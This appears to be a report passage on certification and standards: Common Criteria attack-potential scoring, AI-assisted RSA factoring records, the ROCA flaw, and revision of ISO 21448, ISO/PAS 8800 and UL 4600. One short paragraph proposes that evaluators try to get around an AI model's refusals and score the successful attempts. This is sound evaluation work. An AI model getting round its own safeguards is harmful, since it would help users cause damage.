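The company in this example chooses EAL5. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the maker works out what evidence its requirements call for and submits it with the Security Target to a private testing laboratory. The laboratory checks the evidence against the Security Target, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. A national certification body then reviews the findings and issues the certificate.

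Buyers can read the certificate, the Security Target and a summary report, but they generally can't see which tests the laboratory ran or what it found. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat an evaluation, as Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) point out in *sec-certs*, a study of thousands of certificates.

### Putting a price on an attack

An evaluator who finds a way into the drive has to decide whether it matters, because an attacker with enough time and money can break into almost any product. The evaluator estimates how much time and money the attack would take and compares this estimate, called the attack potential, with the resources of the attackers named in the last column of the table.

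The evaluation methodology, Common Criteria (2022), assigns points for five factors and adds them up. Suppose an expert can recover an encrypted drive's key by measuring how much power its chip draws during decryption. The attack takes two months and requires design information that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement. Later, somebody publishes software that automates the analysis, and a person with ordinary security training can finish in a week.

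| Factor | Original attack | Points | With the new software | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Two months | 7 | One week | 1 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted | 3 | Restricted | 3 |
| Access to the product | Moderate (under a month, fewer than 100 drives) | 4 | Moderate | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Specialised | 4 |
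| **Total** | | **24** | | **15** |

An attack that scores up to 9 points counts as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and 25 or more as Beyond High. The original attack scores 24, which is High. A drive at EAL5 has to withstand attackers only up to Moderate, so it passes, and the flaw stays in the product as a residual vulnerability. With the new software the attack scores 15, which is Moderate, and the same drive would fail even though the company has not changed it.

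A small difference in judgement can change the result. If the evaluator had estimated nine weeks for the original attack instead of eight, the time would have scored 10 points and the total would have been 27, which is rated Beyond High. The flaw would then not have counted against the drive even at EAL7.

The methodology's worked example is loose in a similar way. It concerns a terminal that accepts a number of at least four digits and allows 60 guesses an hour. With 5,026 possible four-digit numbers, an attacker needs about 42 hours on average. Common Criteria gives this attack 1 point. A strict reader of the points table would give it 5, because only access of less than a day counts as easy. Both scores are in the lowest band, so the verdict is the same, but in other cases a four-point difference would change it. For example, the drive would fail if an attack scored 16 but pass if the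 same attack scored 20.

The methodology describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them for particular technologies. Smart card evaluators have their own table. According to slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips, they score finding an attack separately from using it, and a card reaches the top grade only if every successful attack scores at least 31 points. Separate scores are useful because it may take an expert a year to find a flaw, and a thief can then exploit it on another card in an afternoon.

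Attack potential is an estimate of the effort and resources an attack would take, not of how likely it is. The methodology discusses attackers' motivation but gives it no points, because nobody can reliably turn it into a probability. Evaluators also can't score an attack they haven't thought of, and ISO 21448's lists of hazards have the same limit. Evaluators search more widely at higher assurance levels. Up to EAL3, they are expected to know the security bulletins and mailing lists for that type of product, but not particular conference papers or university theses. From EAL4, they have to search those too.

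### The factoring records of September 2026

In September 2026, two researchers, at least one of them using an AI coding agent, made an attack much easier in this way. RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature, depends for its security on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into two primes. Researchers measure progress by factoring public challenge numbers, and the record had stood at 829 bits since February 2020.

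Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September, according to *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026). Reports differ on whether AI helped him. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo) credits GPUs and AI agents, but Scientific American reported that he seemingly used no AI, though it noted conflicting accounts from Cognition's AI, Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the company's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both primes, so anyone can check the result with one multiplication.

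*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that the machines were otherwise idle.

An evaluator could score both records with the points table. The 2020 team needed a few months, so its attack might earn 10 points for time, 6 for expertise and 7 for a very large pool of computers, a total of 23. Neither attack earns points for access or inside knowledge, because anyone can obtain a public key. Weis's attack would earn 2 points for time, for a total of 15. The rating drops from High to Moderate even though the number was 67 bits longer. If the evaluator treated idle GPUs as specialised equipment, the total for Weis's attack would be 12.

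This is only an illustration, because evaluators do not score attacks of this kind. Under Common Criteria, they must leave weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms out of the vulnerability analysis, and ISO/IEC excludes the quality of these algorithms from the criteria. National schemes can arrange separate assessments. Cryptographers also publish recommended key lengths, which they update using factoring records, as a member of the 2020 team told SciTechDaily.

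Those recommendations have left a wide margin. *New RSA number factored* (Cook) estimates that an 862-bit key provides 74 bits of security. A 2048-bit key, the common minimum today, is usually rated at 112 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work, so breaking a 2048-bit key would take roughly 270 billion times as much work as breaking an 862-bit key. Older 1024-bit keys are in more danger. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, Google DeepMind's agents found cheaper ways to factor these keys and to forge signatures made with them.

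Most other attacks have no public series of records. Nobody regularly publishes how long it takes to extract a key from a given type of chip, so a rating made in 2022 can become obsolete without any visible sign.

Reporting rules make this harder to notice. FMV, the Swedish certification body, requires laboratories to report residual vulnerabilities only in the next band above the one they tested for. In an EAL2 evaluation, a laboratory therefore reports a flaw that needs an Enhanced-Basic attack but may leave out one that needs a Moderate attack. FMV's reason is that evaluators would seldom recognise flaws that need the stronger attacks. But if new tools lower the difficulty of attacks by nine points, as in the drive example, a Basic attacker will be able to exploit some unreported flaws, and buyers will have no record of them.

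### Shared tests for one class of product

Two laboratories that evaluate similar products at the same level may run quite different tests. Groups of specialists called technical communities try to prevent this by writing a Protection Profile for one class of product and a supporting document that lists what evaluators should test.

The community for network devices such as routers (ND iTC, 2025) has members from industry, government agencies, testing laboratories and universities. Its supporting document is much more specific than the general methodology. To test the requirement that a device keep a security log, the evaluator must trigger the listed events, including a login by every available method, and check that each log entry has the right format and content. If a device rejects another machine's digital certificate, the log entry must include the reason, for example that the certificate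 has expired. A general note that something is wrong with the certificate does not pass.

A device that fails any of these tests normally fails the evaluation, and the community expects a device that completes all of them to pass. An evaluator can change or skip a test only in rare cases and with the certification body's agreement. The stated goal is comparable, transparent and repeatable results.

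The US scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership, once certified products at whatever assurance level the maker chose. It now requires products to conform to a profile it has approved, so makers can no longer choose a convenient set of threats. An assurance level alone is of little use to a buyer if the maker also chooses which security claims are evaluated. Janovsky and colleagues recall an analysis of a version of Windows that was certified at EAL4 on the assumption that its users were a well-managed community with no hostile members. Few offices connected to the internet could rely on that assumption.

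iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TR 22216:2022*, an overview of a technical report on the 2022 revision, calls the two approaches attack-based and specification-based evaluation. An attack-based evaluator looks for whatever weakness a capable attacker might find. A specification-based evaluator carries out activities that someone has defined in advance. The second approach gives more consistent results, but makers know the tests beforehand, and a router could pass all of them while a flaw remains in a function that no test covers.

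Technical communities also need experience. People have run routers for decades and know what a useful log entry contains. For a new kind of product, there may be no agreement on such details, and the maker would have to fall back on its own Security Target and an assurance level.

### Cost, paperwork and convenient boundaries

An evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Janovsky and colleagues. A large firm can spread that cost over many sales, but a small one may have to stay out of the government market. The certificate also covers only one configuration. If the drive's maker fixes a firmware bug a month after certification, customers have to choose between the certified version and the fixed one, unless the maker gets the change approved as a minor update.

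Europe has tried to limit how long security evaluations take. EN 17640, a standard published in 2022, estimates the work needed for each evaluation task so that a scheme can plan the duration in advance (iTeh Standards, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products*). A time limit makes costs predictable but gives evaluators less opportunity to follow up a suspicion.

Critics have long complained that laboratories evaluate paperwork. This is partly true, since higher levels require more design documents, and Janovsky and colleagues describe the criteria's main assumption as being that a correct development process will most likely produce a secure product. Defenders can reply that the documents help evaluators attack the product. An evaluator with the drive's circuit design can find a weak point faster than one who has only the drive. Laboratories also run penetration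 tests, in which they try to break in. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much of an evaluation goes into attacks and how much into checking documents, because the laboratories' work is confidential.

Makers can also define the target so that it leaves out a product's weakest parts. One network camera received a certificate on the assumption that attackers "have no chance to connect any malicious devices" to its local network. Janovsky and colleagues conclude that the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network interface, which is where most attackers would start. They describe the evidence that makers do this deliberately as anecdotal. They also object that makers pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, which gives a laboratory a reason to pass a product that should fail. The certification body's review is meant to counter this, but it depends largely on what the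 laboratory reports.

### A flaw in certified chips

In 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw called ROCA in a software library that the chip maker Infineon supplied with certified chips. The library generated RSA keys for identity cards, laptops and other devices. It chose primes with a recognisable structure, so an attacker could calculate a private key from the public key with far less work than factoring normally takes. Cards still produced valid signatures that other systems accepted, so a functional test would not have revealed the problem.

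Estonia used such chips in its national identity cards. On 20 June 2017, an Austrian organisation circulated a warning among EU countries that named two products from another company but did not mention Infineon. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which citizens could vote online with the cards. Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the flaw from the two named products through references between certificates. They found more than a hundred related certificates, but not Estonia's, because its cards contained a different certified chip with the same library, although a search that started from the library could find it.

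Certified chips carried the ROCA flaw for years. Common Criteria's exclusion of cryptographic algorithms is only a partly convincing defense, because the flaw was in how Infineon generated keys, not in RSA itself. Common Criteria expects evaluators to check that a maker has implemented an algorithm correctly. Its examples of flawed assumptions to look for also include a random number generator with too little randomness, a problem closely related to ROCA.

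A second case shows that a flaw can arise from how one certified product uses another. A certified software toolbox for chips offered secure and fast versions of the same cryptographic functions, and only the secure ones resisted attackers who measure a chip's power use. The designers of a certified smart card appear to have used the fast ones by mistake. Researchers who attacked the card in 2019 identified the probable cause from the toolbox's Security Target, a public certification document.

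### A study of 5,356 certificates

Individual failures can't show how well certification works in general. Janovsky and colleagues collected 5,356 certificates, 1,631 of them active, and automatically matched the products with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found 89% of them correct.

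The researchers found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certificates, or about 7%. The real share is probably higher, since many flaws never enter the vulnerability database and the program could match only 684 certificates with any product listed there. More than half of those 684 had a vulnerability, but that figure is probably too high, because products often enter the database only when someone reports a flaw in them. The evidence is especially thin for smart cards, with only two distinct vulnerabilities found, one of them ROCA. The researchers left smart cards out of the rest of the analysis because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database.

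About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The other 41% were already public, which looks worse for the laboratories, although some of those products may already have contained a fix. The public documents often don't show whether they did. The most common flaw was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory allocated to it. This is an ordinary programming error, and the mix of errors was similar to that in open-source software.

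The researchers also tested whether products that had stricter evaluations had fewer or milder flaws. They used rank correlation, which is −1 if products with stricter evaluation always have fewer flaws and 0 if there is no relationship.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
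| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Procedures for fixing flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Products evaluated at higher levels had about as many known flaws as others, but the flaws were less severe on average. Defenders of the Common Criteria can fairly cite the lower severity, but it doesn't establish that the evaluations caused it, because makers seek high levels mostly for small, specialised products, which may have milder flaws anyway. Counts of known flaws are also an imperfect measure of security. Products whose makers had committed to procedures for fixing flaws had slightly more known flaws, quite possibly because those makers look for flaws and report them.

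The study had no comparison group of similar uncertified products, so it can't show whether certification makes products more secure. A fair comparison would be hard to arrange because customers who demand certificates also tend to attract more determined attackers.

Makers did not always fix flaws promptly after certification. The researchers read 25 approved updates to products in which a vulnerability had become known. One update left a vulnerable feature in place and revised the manual so that users would keep it switched off. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified. In several updates, the flaws were classed as outside the target of evaluation, and the reasons were given only in a confidential report.

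### Extending the criteria to AI

A working group has drafted ISO/IEC 26160, which extends the criteria to AI. The project began in February 2026, according to the German standards body DIN's record of it, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*. ISO describes two main additions. The document provides notes on how existing assurance requirements and evaluation tasks apply to AI, and it "considers" a new class of functional requirements for AI, alongside existing classes such as those for logging and cryptography.

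The notes will presumably have to specify what counts as design evidence for a trained model. From EAL4 upward, evaluators examine source code to understand how a product works. They can learn little about a neural network's behaviour from the code that runs it, because that behaviour depends on the trained weights. An evaluator could inspect every weight and still not know how the model will respond to an unusual input.

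Another group has started from the Protection Profile. *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act*, presented at the 2026 Common Criteria conference (ICCC) in Rome, describes a modular profile that is "agnostic" in that it covers any kind of system based on machine learning. According to the talk, current practice concentrates on exploiting the model. The speakers instead propose conventional vulnerability analysis and penetration testing of the AI-specific assets defined in a draft European standard, prEN 18282. Laboratories already have the skills for this. Stealing a model's weights from a server, for example, takes much the same methods as stealing a customer database.

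Both projects concern security, which ISO/IEC describes as protecting assets from unauthorised disclosure, modification or loss of use. A certificate of this kind could give a developer's customers some confidence that outsiders can't copy a model's weights, tamper with its training data or read other users' conversations. It would not cover harm the model does while working as intended for an authorised user, such as helping a paying customer with a cyberattack.

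A developer could add a functional requirement that the model refuse such requests. Evaluators could then try to get around the refusals and score the successful attempts with the points table. This would evaluate the safeguard, but the score would not measure how much damage the model could help a person do once the safeguard failed.

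## Provisional specifications and scheduled revision

The working group extending the Common Criteria to AI has to choose requirements before evaluators have much experience with trained models, and it will probably get some of them wrong. Standards bodies prepare for such mistakes by publishing provisional documents and setting dates to review them. These methods can fail if firms build a provisional document into so many contracts and procedures that it becomes permanent, or if a committee revises it so often that firms are still adapting to one version when the next appears.

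### Four types of document

The main types of ISO and IEC document differ in how much agreement they need and how long they may last. The table follows the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued as a single set of procedures for both organisations. Each majority in the table is a share of the participating members that vote. Participating members are the national bodies that take an active part in the committee.

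| Document | Purpose | Requirements? | Vote to publish | Rival documents? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Report (TR) | Give information, such as survey results or the state of the art | No, nor recommendations | Simple majority | Not an issue, as it sets no requirements | Within five years, then at intervals of up to 12 |
| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | Meet an urgent market need | Yes | Simple majority | Yes, unless they conflict with an International Standard | Ends after six years at most |
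| Technical Specification (TS) | Cover a subject still under development, or save a draft standard that failed its vote | Yes | Two-thirds | Yes, unless they conflict with an International Standard | Within five years, then at intervals of up to 12 |
| International Standard | Set rules or guidelines for general use | Yes | Two-thirds, with at most a quarter of all votes against | A PAS or TS may not conflict with it | Within five years, then at intervals of up to 12 |

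A negative vote counts only if it comes with technical reasons. If 20 participating members vote and nobody else does, ten such objections would stop a PAS, seven a TS and six an International Standard. A PAS can therefore be published even if almost half the voting members oppose it. It is also quicker, because the only compulsory stage is a single eight-week vote. A draft International Standard goes through a 12-week vote, and another if the committee then makes technical changes.

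Under the previous edition of the Directives, ISO/IEC (2024), a committee could also publish a failed draft standard as a PAS, so a text that had missed a two-thirds majority could be published with a simple majority. ISO (2026) has removed this option. The committee can still publish the draft as a TS, but this again requires a two-thirds majority. In the example, a draft with exactly six objections would fail as a standard but pass as a TS.

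Competing specifications are useful while experts disagree about how to measure something. One PAS could have manufacturers count missed pedestrians per encounter and another per kilometre, and later accident data might show which count predicts harm better. Manufacturers might also choose whichever count makes their cars look safer. An International Standard limits this competition because no PAS or TS may conflict with it. A committee that turns its specification into an International Standard too early may therefore block a better method.

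### Stability dates and the six-year limit

The 2026 edition replaces ISO's fixed review intervals with stability dates. A stability date is the year through which a committee expects a document to stay unchanged, based on the maturity of the subject and foreseeable changes. Before that date, the committee must review the document and decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. A committee working on machine learning could choose two years, and one working on screw threads could choose five, the maximum for a first edition.

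A PAS lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document. ISO's maximum was already six years under the 2024 rules, which made a PAS valid for up to three years and let the committee extend it once by up to three more. IEC allowed two years and an extension of two, so its maximum has risen from four years to six. An ISO committee can now set the full six years at the outset, so it no longer has to decide after three years whether to extend the PAS.

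The new Directives took effect on 5 October 2026, but according to ISO, stability dates will not replace the old reviews until 1 May 2027.

The change is larger for a TS. The 2024 rules required a committee to review a TS within three years and, if possible, reach agreement to replace it with an International Standard. Now the first review can be five years away, each confirmation can add up to 12 more years, and the number of confirmations is unlimited. A TS confirmed only once could therefore go unchanged for 17 years. ISO still describes a TS as a document for immediate use and feedback that may later become a full standard, but it sets no deadline for that step.

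The outcome of a review also depends on the committee's criteria. Under the 2024 rules, a committee was supposed to withdraw a standard unless at least five countries used it or had adopted it. A weak standard that many firms relied on would easily have met this condition. Under the 2026 rules, committees consider whether a document is still globally relevant and fit for purpose, and whether it has become outdated. They could consider evidence that the standard reduces harm when judging whether it is fit for purpose, but the rules do not require anyone to collect it.

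Committees also have less time to argue. Slides for Japanese standards experts (JISC/JSA, 2026) quote a new rule that cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though an International Standard can have one extension of up to 12 months. A committee that cannot resolve its technical disagreements in time may publish a TS as an intermediate step. The time limit makes it harder for an unsettled question to delay a document for ten years, but it also gives members a reason to leave the question out.

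### ISO 21448: from driver assistance to driverless cars

ISO/PAS 21448 was 54 pages long. ISO (2019) intended it mainly for emergency braking and for driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 of the 0-to-5 automation scale. At those levels, the car helps with steering or speed while a person supervises. ISO said engineers could consider the PAS for higher levels but might need additional measures.

The full standard of June 2022 covers levels 1 to 5. Its nine main clauses and annexes alone fill 158 pages, almost three times the length of the whole PAS. The wider scope suggests that the committee found its chain of causes, from triggering condition to harm, general enough to describe a driverless car. The scope is not evidence that the method makes such cars safe, and driverless fleets had covered far too little distance by 2022 to provide useful accident statistics.

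The new clause on operation is a clearer sign that the committee had learned. The PAS gave guidance on design, verification and validation, which manufacturers largely complete before sale. By 2022, the committee also expected evidence from cars on the road, in line with Kalra and Paddock's 2016 calculations.

The conversion took 41 months, five months longer than the first term of a PAS under the 2024 rules but well within six years. ISO then withdrew the PAS, so the provisional text did not become permanent. Manufacturers had more than three years to learn the method before the full standard replaced it.

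Work on a second edition began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, DIN's German project record. The committee could use this edition to define "hazardous behaviour", a term that Putze and colleagues pointed out in 2023 was left undefined. If the new 36-month limit runs from the start date, the draft must reach the approval stage by October 2028, or a year later with an extension. The first edition would then have been in use for more than six years, longer than a PAS may last.

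### ISO/PAS 8800: general requirements before methods

ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800 on 13 December 2024 and marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, long before any rule required it. The committee first planned to split the document into two PAS parts but abandoned both. On 7 October 2026, it registered two parts of a full International Standard instead.

According to ISO, Part 1 will define the vocabulary and concepts for the whole series. Part 2 will set general requirements and a safety lifecycle that apply to any AI technology and any use in a vehicle. ISO plans later parts that will refine these requirements for specific methods, such as machine learning, and leave room for methods that don't exist yet. The PAS, by contrast, is a single document that deals mainly with machine learning.

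The committee seems to have decided that it knows enough to settle the terms and process steps permanently, but not the technical methods. The short requirements and long optional annexes in the PAS were an early sign of this division. The scope is also simpler. The PAS listed output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors as sources of risk, while the new parts refer only to "AI errors". The committee has probably adopted one concept that covers all of these, although it may still divide AI errors into types in part 1.

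Separate parts should make revision easier. When developers adopt a new kind of network, the committee could revise the part on machine learning and leave part 2 alone, so a manufacturer would not have to rewrite its whole process. The committee could also publish a part on methods as a TS, and allow a competing TS, while part 2 remained a full standard. The drawback for buyers is that, if part 2 appears first, a supplier could truthfully claim to meet it before ISO has published anything specific about testing a neural network.

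On 2 June 2026, the committee began two companion Technical Reports, which DIN lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. A Technical Report can't contain even a recommendation, so the committee can describe several metrics without preferring any of them. This only partly answers the complaint by Hodge and colleagues that ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't tell manufacturers how to verify safety. A Technical Report may still be the right form for now, because if many teams report that a metric misled them, the committee can leave it out of the later parts without withdrawing a requirement.

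ISO/PAS 8800 could lapse before Parts 1 and 2 are published. The PAS can last until the end of 2030. Parts 1 and 2 must reach the approval stage by October 2029, or by October 2030 with an extension. ISO then has up to 12 weeks to send out the final draft, six weeks for the vote and six weeks to publish. A project that used all of this time, including the extension, would be published in March 2031, about three months after the PAS lapsed. The committee could prevent the gap by converting the PAS into a TS, which has no maximum life.

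### UL 4600: three editions in three years

UL does not label its standard provisional, but it revised UL 4600 faster than ISO revised either of its documents. The first edition appeared on 1 April 2020. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* (2022), the panel soon resumed work. The second edition followed on 15 March 2022 and the third on 17 March 2023. UL has not published a new edition in the more than three and a half years since.

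Some changes filled gaps in the original list of topics. In the second edition, for example, UL added a requirement that occupants or authorised operators be able to get out safely whenever they want. A panel of specialists had not included this requirement in this form two years earlier, though it seems obvious for a vehicle with no driver to ask. This supports UL's own warning that its requirements may not be sufficient.

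UL started a separate standard for autonomous trucks, UL 4600-2, but panel members concluded that trucks and cars did not differ enough to justify it. UL merged the two groups and added truck examples to the third edition instead (UL, 2023). A standard built on an argument probably extends to new products more easily than one built on tests, because a truck maker can answer the same question about stopping distance with different numbers.

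The third edition also defines one preferred form of safety performance indicator more precisely. Koopman and a colleague had published a proposal for such a definition in 2021, about two years before the idea reached the standard. Anyone can take part in revisions as a stakeholder, according to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, although only panel members vote.

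UL also added requirements on how a vehicle behaves after an incident. It did so more than six months before the best-known example of the issue, the Cruise crash of October 2023. The panel has not issued a new edition in response to the crash. Its members may consider the 2023 text adequate, or they may not have agreed on a change, and we can't tell which from the edition dates.

The third edition of UL 4600 appeared only a year after the second. This created less work than it might have for companies that had already started a safety case, because most additions to UL 4600 are questions that a safety case must answer, often with evidence the team already has. A new requirement about doors or sensors could take much more work, because it might mean changing the vehicle.

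### Common Criteria: corrections between editions

Far more documents depend on the Common Criteria than on the automotive standards. Protection Profiles quote the criteria, supporting documents explain how to test against the profiles, and thousands of certificates depend on both. According to the Common Criteria, supporting documents replace the separate interpretations that individuals would otherwise make for a technology. Some are mandatory if other member countries are to recognise a certificate, and others are only guidance.

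The 2022 edition changed the structure of the criteria so much that ISO/IEC published a Technical Report to explain it. According to iTeh Standards, the report maps the old documents to the new ones, gives reasons for the new concepts and offers advice on moving between them. The fifth edition (May 2026) changed far less. In the introductory part, ISO/IEC (2026) updated terms, clarified some rules about profiles and corrected mistakes. In the part on assurance, it updated terms and added one missing element.

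Between these editions, the members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, an agreement under which countries accept each other's certificates, maintained a list of corrections and interpretations. Evaluators must apply the latest version. The list grew from 188 pages in the arrangement's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024) to 263 pages by October 2025, in its *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025).

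Many entries only repair cross-references, but others affect what a requirement means. One adds a missing "and" between two conditions that must both hold before a further requirement applies. Another, dated December 2023 and again October 2025, rewrites the explanation of when a profile conforms to a package of requirements. Each entry is mandatory, recommended or still open, so an evaluator can see which questions the members have settled. The Common Criteria had existed for more than 25 years when the 2022 edition appeared, and users who applied it closely still found much to correct.

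Revision can also create new problems. Products at the highest assurance levels need a mathematical model of their security policy. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria required this model to cover all of a product's security functions. *EUCC and CCv3.1 FAQ*, published by the certification body TrustCB, called this "no longer practical". A European working group then defined a smaller minimum scope for three Protection Profiles. In December 2025, three years after the new criteria came out, the European Union's cybersecurity agency issued its own transition rules in *Formal methods* (ENISA, 2025).

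The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's *Transition Policy to CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2023) phased in the new criteria. Most new evaluations could use the old criteria if they started by 30 June 2024, but products that had to match an old profile exactly had until 31 December 2025. A product evaluated under the new criteria can still claim to meet an old profile until the end of 2027.

Even this was too fast for some of the groups that write profiles. JISEC's *CC/CEM*, the Japanese scheme's guide, reports that new versions of several shared profiles were late, so makers would have had too little time to switch before the 2025 deadline. Japan now accepts applications under an old profile until six months after its successor appears. However much notice makers receive, they can't follow a new standard until the documents that apply it to their products exist.

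Later corrections pass down the same chain. DSC iTC (2026), a technical community that maintains one of these profiles, updated its profile in May 2026 to refer to the list of corrections published more than seven months earlier, in October 2025. It also had to change its supporting document.

### Revision by date, after an event and for one product

The precedents combine three kinds of revision. A committee can revise its document on a schedule or in response to an event, and a company can revise the argument for its own product while the standard stays the same. The table gives the intervals between some of the changes to the documents.

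| Change | Interval |
|---|---|
| UL 4600, second edition to third | 12 months |
| ISO/PAS 8800, publication to decision to revise | 14 months |
| Common Criteria corrections, version 1.1 to 1.2 | 20 months |
| UL 4600, first edition to second | 23 months |
| ISO/PAS 21448 to ISO 21448 | 41 months |
| ISO/IEC 15408, fourth edition to fifth | 45 months |

Scheduled revision is the best way to keep a provisional text from becoming permanent, but only if the document expires unless somebody acts. The six-year limit on a PAS works this way. A busy or divided committee will lose its PAS, whereas it could keep a TS by confirming it. A committee can avoid the limit by converting the PAS into a TS, which the 2024 rules explicitly allowed without any change to the text. However, conversion requires two-thirds of the votes, more than the PAS needed in the first place. Even after withdrawal, a document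 remains in contracts that already cite it.

Scheduled dates help firms follow changes by letting them plan ahead, but a committee may still revise a document before its stability date. The dates are also a poor guide to when the science will change. Software that cuts an attack from two months to one week could appear a month after a committee confirms its document for the next 12 years.

ISO committees can respond to events between scheduled reviews in several ways. They can start a revision at any time. They can also amend part of a standard, a Technical Specification or a Technical Report, but not a Publicly Available Specification. A third amendment requires a new edition. They can correct an error that might lead to unsafe use, but not information that has become outdated. Since October 2026, they can also answer an urgent question from a laboratory or certification body within four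 weeks of accepting it, as long as the answer changes no requirement. For documents that need frequent changes, they can set up a standing maintenance agency.

All of these depend on somebody deciding to act. The Directives do not list accidents or discoveries that oblige a committee to reopen a standard, so a weak standard can stay unchanged after a serious accident if its committee sees no need to revise it. A committee could reduce this risk by naming such events in advance, for example a death that its list of hazards did not cover. Event-driven revisions are also the most likely to come faster than firms can comply, because nobody can schedule them and several events may come close together. Japan's rule for late profiles suggests a partial remedy, in which a committee corrects its text as soon as it learns of a problem but counts firms' deadline from the day the documents they need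 are ready.

A company can revise its own safety case faster than any committee can revise a standard. According to UL, the safety case under UL 4600 has to support the first vehicle and every later software update. An operator can respond the same day an indicator crosses its threshold. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 also provide for monitoring in the field. None of this changes the rules for other firms.

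Correcting individual safety cases does little to keep a weak standard from becoming permanent. If ten companies each discover that wet leaves make their shuttles slide, all ten can correct their safety cases, but the standard may still not mention leaves when an eleventh company reads it. UL 4600 doesn't require companies to publish what they learn, and competitors have little reason to volunteer it. Frequent private repairs may even make the standard look better than it is, because the committee hears about fewer accidents. UL's open proposal process helps only if an engineer at one of the ten companies is free to submit the problem. A committee could instead require companies to report each failed claim anonymously before its next review.

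## The legal weight of provisional and argument-based standards

UL 4600 requires a company to repair its safety case when a claim in it proves false, but nobody can enforce this unless a court, a contract or a law gives the standard force. Apart from contracts, standards gain force in four main ways. A company may follow a standard voluntarily, and a court may later use it to judge how careful the company was. A legislature may demand a safety case without naming a standard for writing it. An official body may certify products against a standard. In the European Union, following certain standards gives a company's product a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat it as lawful unless they can show otherwise.

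### Voluntary use and liability

In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what careful companies do. If the hospital shuttle slid on wet leaves and hit a visitor, the visitor's lawyer could ask why the operator had never worked through UL 4600's list of hazards. Having done so would help the operator's defense but would not settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

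European product liability law does not require the victim to prove negligence. Under the EU's 2024 directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Departing from a voluntary standard does not automatically create this presumption. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. An early standard weakens the defence, because a manufacturer can hardly argue that a problem was undiscoverable, such as rain defeating a sign detector, once a committee has described it in a provisional specification.

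A safety case can help either side in court. The shuttle operator's notes on wet leaves and its lower autumn speed limit would show care, but a recorded warning that the company dismissed in one line would show that it knew of the danger. Company lawyers may therefore advise engineers to write less down, which would make the safety case less useful for finding hazards.

### The EU's approval of driverless vehicles

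*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a manufacturer of driverless vehicles to convince a national approval authority that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer submits its hazard analysis, acceptance criteria, test results and the reasoning that connects them. The regulation does not prescribe a standard for that reasoning, so the manufacturer could follow UL 4600 or organise it another way.

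The regulation sets a threshold that ISO 21448 left to society. A risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. A footnote gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, though a manufacturer may justify another. At the 25 miles per hour that Kalra and Paddock assumed, that is one death per 250 million miles, compared with the rate they used for American drivers, one per 92 million. To demonstrate the lower rate with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive about 750 million miles without a death, nearly three times Waymo's total through June 2026. The manufacturer therefore has to rely on an argument. It must also show that risk does not rise in any safety-relevant scenario, so it cannot offset extra danger to cyclists with safer motorway driving.

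Some requirements are ordinary pass/fail tests. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road layout, so the manufacturer cannot prepare for only one version of a test.

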